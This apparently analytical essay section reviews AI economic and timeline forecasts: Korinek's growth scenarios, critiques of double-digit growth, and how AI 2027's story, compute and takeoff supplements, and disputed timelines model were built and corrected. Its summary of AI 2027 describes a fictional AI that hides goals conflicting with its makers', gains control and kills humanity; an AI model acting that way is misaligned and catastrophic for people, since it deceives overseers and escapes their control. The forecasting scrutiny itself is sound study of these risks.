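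In every scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in its rental price. They chose half the value used in an earlier study and acknowledge that nobody has measured this number. If supply grows by only 1 per cent instead, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21 per cent, and the average wage is 9 per cent lower than without AI. If unlimited capital is available at the old price, GDP rises by 43 per cent and the average wage by 30 per cent. The data therefore do not establish whether the average worker gains or loses in this scenario.

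They also set σ at 0.5 throughout, following an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates are above 1, and at those values unautomated work no longer caps output. The choice of σ matters less by 2030, when AI does at most 30 per cent of the economy's work, than it would in a model that runs to full automation.

#### Survey answers as inputs

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to compare their scenarios with public opinion. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from routine business emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job. They then turned each person's answers into model inputs, much as Kok's teams did with the words in a storyline.

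The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030. All eight would correspond to 95 per cent of cognitive work, which makes up 62 per cent of the economy's tasks. Multiplying six eighths by these two shares gives about 44 per cent of the economy's tasks within AI's reach. This calculation seems to give an email and a Nobel-level discovery equal weight, although offices spend far more time on email.

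The answers implied a median GDP gain of 8.6 per cent, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3. The two figures are close partly because the remaining inputs, including the supply of capital and the number of new human tasks, came from the substantial scenario. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and the middle half of their results ranged from 3 to 19 per cent. About 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks suited to it, so a single "public scenario" doesn't show how deeply respondents disagreed.

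#### The feedbacks it leaves out

Korinek and colleagues leave out the further job losses that can follow when unemployed workers spend less. They also leave out financial crises, catastrophes and advances in robotics, and they assume that a displaced office worker who finds a job in construction immediately earns the full construction wage. Accounting for any of these except robotics would tend to make the extreme scenario worse than it appears in the table.

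They also omit most of the loop at the centre of Davidson's model. In their version, AI helps research only by enlarging the economy and therefore the research budget. A lasting 1 per cent increase in research eventually adds about 0.35 per cent to the stock of ideas. If that makes the economy and the research budget 0.35 per cent larger, the next round adds only about 0.12 per cent, and the effect dies away. For the loop to sustain itself, each 1 per cent increase in ideas would have to lead to about 2.9 per cent more research. That might happen if AI did the research, since better ideas could then produce both more AI researchers and more capable ones.

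As a result, even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound. They say users can treat any gains from AI improving itself as already included in the productivity gain per task, so someone who expects AI to speed up AI research must estimate the effect elsewhere and include it in the figure they enter.

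The extreme scenario has already become a story in the press. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spreads quickly. It also reports him as saying that AI would do almost all knowledge-based tasks in this scenario. In the paper, AI does about half of those tasks, and it does 90 per cent of that half without a person.

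### The case against double-digit growth

Early in the month the paper was released, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argued in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that something like the extreme scenario was very unlikely. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing very fast, but consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline.

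They advise readers to think about income levels before growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7 per cent a year doubles in 15 years, while growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make it ten times as large over the same period. They suspect that most people would choose a lower growth rate if they first had to say how rich they expected to be.

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce an explosion. If machines did all the work, growth would be:

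growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose society invests 25 per cent of its output and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. If one unit of output takes 3.5 units of capital, as in Korinek's economy before AI, growth is about 2 per cent a year. If it takes only one unit of capital, growth is 20 per cent. Industrial capital in World3 grows by the same arithmetic, except that World3 also includes resource depletion.

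They list five conditions that would all have to hold in practice:

- automation is fast and reaches the whole economy;
- people keep spending heavily on what AI can produce, instead of on personal services, land and other things it can't;
- somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain;
- AI automates research and technology advances explosively.

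The second condition, which is the substitution problem again, is the hardest to dismiss. Diane Coyle raises the third in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She criticises the Anthropic scenarios, and most economic studies of AI, for focusing on supply without asking what people will want the higher productivity for.

The fifth condition may be stricter than necessary. In Korinek's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 per cent although the research channel contributes very little. Moll and Imas could answer that the assumed jump in AI's productivity would itself require explosive progress in AI research. But that progress would be in one technology, and the rapid spread of that technology could produce a year or two of very fast growth.

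Moll and Imas have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would still win if growth reached 12 per cent, though they would have been wrong that it would stay below 10 per cent.

The best reply is Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), published three years earlier. It considers nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concludes that none decisively rules out such growth. Its main argument is that a society can build AI workers much faster than it can raise and educate people. Normally, adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. But if the machines are also the workers, both grow together, and the larger economy can pay for more research, which raises output further.

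This is a strong argument against the view that explosive growth is impossible, but Moll and Imas don't hold that view. Their claim is about the next 10 to 15 years, when the speed of adoption matters more than the eventual limit. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu adds that double-digit growth has happened many times in economies catching up with richer ones. Those countries could copy factories and methods that already worked elsewhere, whereas a country at the frontier would have to work out for itself how to reorganise its hospitals and building sites around AI.

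### Which assumptions separate the results

Korinek's formula for productivity roughly reproduces the result of a well-known sceptic, the economist Daron Acemoglu. In a 2024 calculation that Cunningham summarises, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20 per cent of tasks, that firms would profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, and that each automated task would save 27 per cent of labour costs. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade, in line with his published ceiling of 0.71 per cent. With the extreme scenario's inputs, the same formula gives about 14 per cent by 2030, a roughly twentyfold difference that comes entirely from the inputs.

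People also disagree about what AI progress would do to the economy. The economist Ezra Karger and his colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public to forecast growth under the same three descriptions of AI progress. Even under the rapid-progress description, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4 per cent, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

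The form of the question also affects growth forecasts. The median American's answers about AI in Korinek's survey implied 5.3 per cent growth in 2030, whereas the public in Karger's study, asked about growth directly, forecast 4 per cent or less even with rapid AI progress. The surveys differ in timing and wording, but the contrast suggests that a model can turn people's views about AI into a growth forecast they would not have made themselves.

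Researchers will soon be able to check some of these assumptions against data. Korinek's three scenarios share estimates for mid-2026: AI could do 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 per cent of all work. On the paper's growth curves, that last share would rise by mid-2027 to about 1.9 per cent in the modest scenario, 2.8 in the substantial and 4.5 in the extreme.

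The first two scenarios will be hard to tell apart, because a modest error in either the 14 per cent or the one-tenth figure could hide the difference. The 14 per cent comes from how people use one company's AI, and the one-tenth figure is a rounded judgement, set below the 18 per cent of firms that reported using AI in late 2025. The extreme scenario should be easier to test, because AI's share of all work would have to more than triple in a year.

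## AI 2027: how the story and its supplements were made together

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story about the next few years of AI that draws on a count of compute like Aschenbrenner's and a takeoff calculation related to Davidson's. The team published it in April 2025 with five research supplements that set out the forecasts behind parts of the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, have since described how they worked. Their accounts show that some forecasts shaped the story, while others were mostly used to check it.

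In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2027, China steals one of its systems, Agent-2, and OpenBrain automates coding. Over the rest of the year, AI takes over the research and becomes much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. It also develops goals that conflict with its makers' goals, and hides them. When researchers find evidence of this, company leaders and government officials have to decide whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind. In one ending, they keep racing. Governments and companies give the AI more and more control, and in 2030 it kills humanity with a bioweapon. In the other ending, they slow down, switch to AI whose reasoning people can monitor, and build a superintelligence that gives a small committee power over the world.

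### Written one period at a time

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

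Lifland pointed out a weakness of this method in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. An event with a 3 per cent chance each month has roughly an even chance of happening within two years, but a writer who always picks the most likely next development will never include it. The team tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks they should probably have included more surprises.

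They wrote the race ending without a particular outcome in mind. For the slowdown ending, they wanted a good outcome and looked for a path to it, much as Meadows's group did with its stable worlds. They tried to write a version in which making AI safe takes longer than a few months, but could not find one with believable geopolitics. Lifland agreed that in the published version humanity is luckier in several places than it should expect. That makes the slowdown weaker as a forecast, but the failed attempts were still informative.

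### What each supplement contributed

In 2025 Kokotajlo went over the order of the work with Lifland and posted a summary in an online discussion. They had written the story and the supplements in parallel for months, revising both.

| Supplement | Subject | How the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How many chips the leading company will have | Copied the figures into the story |
| Timelines | When AI will outdo the best human coders | Mostly as a check on a date they had already chosen |
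| Takeoff | How quickly superintelligence will follow | To choose the milestones and the speed of research at each, then as a check |
| AI goals | What advanced AI will want | To choose the AI's goals in the story |
| Security | Whether spies can steal AI systems | Partly as a check, partly for details of the theft and cyberattacks |

These are the authors' recollections, and Kokotajlo admitted that he and Lifland could not remember everything. They were unsure, for example, whether an early takeoff model had changed the speed of events in the story. But the two accounts largely agree, and neither gives the more flattering version, in which the story came out of the models.

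The team began the goals supplement because they did not know what an advanced AI would want. They wrote out several hypotheses, but the story could use only one, so they chose the most likely. In the story, the AI comes to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving this outcome a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

The security supplement confirmed that a theft was likely and supplied some of its details. According to AI 2027's *Footnotes*, the successor to the stolen system is a file of about 10 terabytes. OpenBrain closes many of its fast internet connections, so a similar theft would now take more than three months, at a rate of at most about 1.3 megabytes a second.

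AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends the trend in time horizons, and critics soon disputed its equations. But the story's date came from earlier reasoning. In early 2024 Kokotajlo thought AI was good at most things except long tasks, which companies had barely begun to train it for. This view and a crude early model led him to 2027. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation designed the website, compared the published timelines model to a rough estimate in the middle of a blog post, made to check that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo replied that this was somewhat accurate but undersold the modelling.

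### The compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures the world's AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. It projects that chips of a given size will become 1.35 times as powerful each year and that factories will make 1.65 times as many. Multiplied together, these rates increase the world's stock about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

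Dean bases the rate of 1.65 on two bottlenecks, the packaging that joins chips to their memory and the memory itself. He expects raw capacity for both to double each year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

He next estimates that the leading company's share of the stock will rise from about 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20 per cent three years later, as investors pay for larger data centres. Because the stock is also growing, the amount the company uses would grow 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold over the three years.

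The last step is to work out how many AI researchers the company can run. Dean assumes it spends 6 per cent of its compute on running them, because running more would leave too little for their experiments.

| | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's compute (H100-equivalents) | 7 million | 15 million |
| Used to run AI researchers | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Size of the AI model (parameters) | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
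| Copies running at once | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Speed of each copy (tokens a second) | 230 | 430 |

Speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can read their memory. Dean imagines a special chip for 2027 that reads 720 terabytes a second, and the company has 4,000 of them in the first quarter. Its model could be spread over groups of four chips, with each group running 300 copies. To produce one token for every copy, a group has to read the 5-terabyte model and 0.025 terabytes of working notes per copy, or 12.5 terabytes in total. Four chips read 2,880 terabytes a second, so each copy produces about 230 tokens a second. The 1,000 groups together run 300,000 copies, which matches the table.

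The company could also run fewer copies faster. In the story, OpenBrain runs about 200,000 copies at 30 times human thinking speed, which is the same total amount of thinking as Dean's average for the year of about 300,000 copies at 20 times.

Lifland told AXRP that the team "ported" these forecasts into the story and that they were easy to adjust later. For example, a writer could change the company's chip count from 15 million to 12 million without changing the plot.

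The story also influenced some of Dean's estimates. He says that his estimates of chip production and of each company's share are relatively independent of the story, while the rest depend far more on the rapid progress it describes. For example, he shrinks the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion between the first and last quarters of 2027 because the story's AI researchers have made it more efficient. The number of chips is therefore some evidence for the story, but Dean estimates the number of AI researchers at the end of 2027 by assuming that much of the story has already happened.

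### The takeoff calculation

The team first wrote a practice scenario, which they mostly abandoned. Its takeoff followed a simplified form of Davidson's model. For the published story they used a different calculation, which *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains. It takes the superhuman coder's arrival in March 2027 from the story and estimates how long three further milestones would take. It assumes that compute stays fixed, so all the progress comes from better software.

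For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help. They then divide by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with humans alone:

calendar time = human-only time ÷ progress multiplier

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Date in the model (median) | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
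| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The first step, from coder to researcher, takes humans four years unless the coder already has a researcher's skills. At a constant multiplier of 5, it would take almost ten months. But the AI improves along the way, so the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. It grows by the same percentage with each year's worth of human work completed.

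| Human work completed | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 to 7.5 | 2.0 months |
| Second year | 7.5 to 11 | 1.3 months |
| Third year | 11 to 17 | 0.9 months |
| Fourth year | 17 to 25 | 0.6 months |
| All four years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |

The simulation's median is slightly shorter, about 0.3 years, because Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that the coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the step takes no time. The same arithmetic shortens the second step from 19 years to less than four months and the third from 95 years to two months, so the third step, which would take humans the longest, takes the least time.

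So halving all the multipliers would double the time each step takes. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which fast, cheap coding would help research, such as catching bugs before they ruin an experiment, and guessed a range for each. Multiplying these gave 5.8, and they settled on 5. The same kind of list gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they thought was too high, so they replaced it with two estimates based on small surveys, 26 and 24.

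They were surprised that the two estimates agreed so well, but the estimates are not independent. Both include a factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the company's best, which comes from asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The jump from 25 to 250 is also based on these eight people's answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that if listing the benefits gives far too high a figure for the researcher, it may do the same for the coder.

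The human-only times are just as uncertain. For the second step, they assume that it takes about 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and 5 more to match the best, which raises the total by half. They define the next milestone as twice as far away, so the total has to rise by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, and the difference is the 19 years they give for this step. If the 5 years were 10, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19.

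The AI 2027 team acknowledges that its forecast relies on intuitive judgement. Its 80 per cent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, even though the simulation leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers. The simulation also leaves out growth in compute, which would speed up progress.

Most of the story's dates are close to the model's medians, but superintelligence arrives four months before its median. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they kept adjusting the forecasts after they had "locked in" the story. The superhuman coder's multiplier also differs, at 4 in the story and 5 in the supplement, and AI 2027's *Research*, the page that introduces the supplements, gives 2028 for superintelligence. None of these differences matters much to the forecast because its intervals are so wide. But the wide intervals also make the model a weak check on the story, since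 almost any date from the middle of 2027 onwards would have been consistent with it.

### A median of 2028 and a story set in 2027

When the team started writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the year by which he saw a 50 per cent chance of it. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028, but the story stayed in 2027. He says in AI Futures Project's history of the forecasts, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), that the main reason for the change was the timelines work Lifland was developing with Nikola Jurkovic. Lifland's median moved earlier, from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2031 at publication, partly because the models gave earlier dates than he had expected.

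The team justified this by calling 2027 the mode, or most likely single year. In a made-up forecast, AGI has a 15 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative chance reaches 50 per cent only at the end of 2028, and there is a 65 per cent chance that 2027 ends without AGI. The mode is correct, but a reader who sees only that will expect AGI sooner than the forecast implies.

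In its first footnote, AI 2027 gives the authors' median as "somewhat longer" than the story's timeline and describes the story as "something like our mode". On launch day, Alexander wrote more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about one future in five would move faster. AI 2027's introduction calls the story the team's "best guess".

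When the team published new forecasts at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared its old mode with its new medians, which made the change look larger than it was. AI Futures Project calls this comparison wrong but concedes that the team had not reported its old medians prominently. In November 2025, the project added a note about the mode and the medians to the story's introduction.

Kokotajlo says they considered moving the story back by about a year. They decided against it because rewriting would have been slow and he thought the story's implications would stay much the same. The second reason is a good one for the main warnings, because governments have much the same reasons to prepare for an AI that could deceive its makers while two countries race to build it, whether that happens in 2027 or 2028.

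It is less convincing for the details. The decision to race or slow down falls in the second half of 2027, and moving it a year later would put it in the middle of a US presidential election. Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth of chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold, so the compute figures themselves would have had to change along with their dates. Lifland also told AXRP that if automating coding takes longer than expected, each gain in ability probably needs more compute and better algorithms than the team thought, which makes a slower takeoff more likely. By that reasoning, a story set in 2028 should also have unfolded somewhat more slowly.

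A more general objection is that people stop updating a story to match its model when revising it takes too much work. Lifland said that changing the dates or the speed of takeoff would have been so much work that the team made few changes. The compute figures were easy to change, and the team kept them up to date. How far a forecast could alter the story thus depended partly on how much rewriting it would require, and the forecasts that mattered most to the plot would have required the most. In Story-and-Simulation the storyline is usually easier to revise than the model, but here the model was easier to revise.

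Kokotajlo responds that the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had given very different results and convinced them that 2027 was implausible. A one-year shift is small in a forecast this uncertain, and two months before publication is late to start again. But he doesn't say how different the results would have had to be, so nobody outside the team can tell how large a disagreement would have led to a rewrite. By January 2026 his median had moved to the end of 2030, while the published story still had AI automating its own research in 2027.

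## The dispute over AI 2027's timelines model and the models that followed

Eli Lifland estimates that the timelines supplement took about a twentieth of the effort that went into the AI 2027 story. Even so, it drew much of the most detailed criticism. Lifland wrote it with Nikola Jurkovic and professional forecasters from FutureSearch to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. AI 2027 defines this as an AI that would let a company use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 agents for every research engineer it has, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

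### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

One method extends the trend in time horizons. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, and about every 3.5 months from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

They also had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years of working time and Jurkovic a month and a half. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have new models before the public does. Finally, they shortened the estimated time to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

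The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that a computer can score. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human on these tasks. For each way real work is harder than the benchmark, they then added time, measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
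| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland's range for vague instructions runs from 0.8 to 45 months, and he got it by combining three guesses with the help of an AI model, o3-mini. FutureSearch's total is more than twice Jurkovic's, and there is almost no data to show which is more accurate.

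Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder, with AI's help included, was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second. His own forecast, after considering factors that neither method covered, was 2030.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

For the horizon trend, Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that doublings keep taking the same time, 45 per cent that they get shorter and 10 per cent that they get longer. When they get shorter, growth is faster than exponential, or "superexponential". The model then makes each doubling take 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is:

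time = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. Infinitely many doublings starting in March 2025 would therefore finish by December 2028. If every doubling instead takes 4.5 months, n doublings take 4.5n months and the horizon never becomes infinite.

| Horizon to reach, in working time | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if doublings stay at 4.5 | Months if each is 10% shorter |
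|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 23 | 18 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23 | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. It costs an extra 28 months with constant doublings and only about 8 with shrinking ones. Someone who accepts the shrinking curve therefore hardly needs to know what a superhuman coder requires. (The table leaves out AI's help with research, which brings all the dates forward.)

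### The objections and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of both methods. He mainly criticized the superexponential growth curve. Another writer, who defended imperfect forecasts in a reply titled *The practical value of flawed models*, also doubted the curve and had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying the simulation.

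The supplement gave two reasons for assuming that each doubling in task length would take 10 per cent less time than the last. It argued first that an AI able to plan and correct its mistakes over a month needs few new skills for a two-month task, so going from one month to two should be easier than going from one day to two. Under the 10 per cent assumption, it would take a little over a third less time. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. The supplement also pointed to the faster trend since 2024, which he thought might be a one-off gain.

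It also argued that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal replied that this would instead mean progress has been slower than it looks, because if the early models sat unreleased for months, progress since then has taken longer than the release dates suggest. The team withdrew the argument.

It kept the curve, though Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that their choice of this particular curve was fairly arbitrary. They added that ruling out inherently shrinking doubling times, while keeping the rest of the model, would still leave a more than 10 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

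In 2026, Lifland explained more fully to AXRP his main reason for expecting superexponential growth. He expects that an AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, so the curve must reach infinity at some point. He now gives about 90 per cent probability to some form of superexponential growth. But this argument does not establish when the horizon would become infinite. If each doubling took 1 per cent less time than the last, the curve would still reach infinity, but after 450 months instead of 45. Lifland acknowledges that the curve's shape is very hard to set. He chose it mainly by writing down how difficult various jumps in task length seemed to him, before he saw what those judgements implied for the curve, and he gave a little weight to past data.

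The starting point hardly matters on the curve where doubling times shrink. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. By the formula above, the extra 36 doublings add only eight months to the time needed to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon. The simulation's median did move to 2035, because reaching that horizon from 15 nanoseconds would take much longer if doubling times stayed constant. The fault therefore most affects the early dates, which the story relied on.

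Lifland answered that someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also consider it less likely that doubling times shrink. In a revision dated May 2025, he made shrinking doubling times more likely as horizons lengthen. titotal found this odd, because doubling times in the revised model usually stay constant at first, so the recent speed-up in METR's data no longer supports the curve. Lifland replied that the argument about skills is stronger for long tasks, but they did not settle the disagreement.

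titotal ran the equations backwards from 2025 to see whether they reproduced the time horizons METR had already measured. With the forecasters' central values, the curve with shrinking doubling times fitted very poorly, and the one with a constant doubling time fitted roughly. Part of the mismatch came from the adjustment for AI's help with research, which gave a speed-up factor of about 0.6 for 2022, implying that AI was slowing research down.

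In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo said they had not looked closely at this part. By December they had found a bug in it. If AI multiplied research speed by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived, the multiplier halfway there should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. AI 2027 now states that the bug made the model's median about nine months earlier. The intended formula also fixes the problem titotal had noticed, because its multiplier approaches 1 further back in time and never falls below it.

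He then fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, and they matched it about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. Across a wider set of six curves, none of which he endorsed, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The team agreed that more testing against data would be good but did not think every important factor could be tested. Its longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". That is a reasonable argument for building the model, but it gives readers no reason to prefer any one of the six curves.

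The second method had a similar problem. The supplement shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used ranges of dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves. They defended using judgement to adjust a fit, agreed to make the adjustment clear, and conceded that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model.

The team made its largest concessions over a graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed time horizons rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo had posted versions with newer AI models added, as weak evidence for the forecast. titotal found that the timelines code had not produced the curve. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, but the model used 10 per cent. The last data point was plotted at 30 minutes, although METR had measured 15, and the two oldest AI models were missing.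 Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it did not represent them. The team apologised and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

#### What the corrections did to the dates

Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted the May revision. It moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 under the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the second. Most of the change in the first method came from diminishing returns. Software improvements get harder to find, so doubling the research effort does not permanently double the pace of progress. In its longer response, the team puts the first method's median at November 2029 after all the corrections that Johnson and titotal prompted.

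The team rejects most of titotal's criticisms and denies that the model was "bad". But it had used the model mostly to check a story in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The published median was five months later than the story's date and the corrected median is 32 months later, so the check was reassuring partly because of mistakes. Lifland's personal forecast of 2030 was closer to the corrected median. He had made it later than either method's result because he expected errors he couldn't identify.

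### One model for timelines and takeoff

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its separate timelines and takeoff calculations with a single AI Futures Model. Davidson's model and GATE had estimated the compute needed for AGI by comparison with the human brain. The new model estimates it by extrapolating METR's time horizons. It assumes that horizons depend on effective compute rather than on the date, so they grow more slowly if companies run short of chips or researchers.

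The calculation has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** Horizons lengthen until AI can replace a company's whole coding staff. The project calls such a system an Automated Coder. It is a lower bar than the superhuman coder.
2. **Automating research judgement.** AI gets better at what the project calls research taste, which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher.
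3. **Feedback.** AI now does all the software research, and better AI does it faster. But good ideas also become harder to find, and experiments still need chips.

The last stage again depends on whether doublings get shorter. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into about 3.3 times the length of the first. In the new model's central case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if better judgement is the only thing driving progress. That feedback alone therefore doesn't make doublings shorter in the central case, though it does in 38 per cent of simulations.

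With central parameter values, and with each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the last, the old horizon method gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years between these dates to a smaller boost from AI before the superhuman coder arrives. New parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the compute that experiments need each account for about one year.

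Most of the change came from rewriting the equations, and only a small part came from new evidence about AI. This suggests that further rewriting could move the date by years again. Kokotajlo's own test supports this. With a constant doubling time and his other settings unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034, five years later than before. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the recent pace, it arrives in 2030.

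The model did change its makers' minds, however. Kokotajlo felt that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly went with the model's longer timelines. Lifland added more than a year to the model's output to account for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

### Coding uplift and revenue

The forecasts then moved earlier. AI Productivity (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One of three reasons was a switch to a newer version of METR's time-horizon measurements.

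In August the project changed how it estimates the compute needed for an Automated Coder. Titotal's critique had made plain two weaknesses of using time horizons: nobody knew which horizon to aim for, and the estimate depended on the shape of the curve. The team kept time horizons as one anchor and added two more.

The anchor it prefers is coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

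months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, it would reach that level in spring 2028. The full model also includes changes in compute, staff and AI's own contribution.

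Today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 on average, but they may well overrate a tool they build. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting uplift of 4 gives 13 months (late 2027), and one of 1.04 gives 44 months (spring 2030). This range is still much narrower than the one titotal got by changing the shape of the horizon curve.

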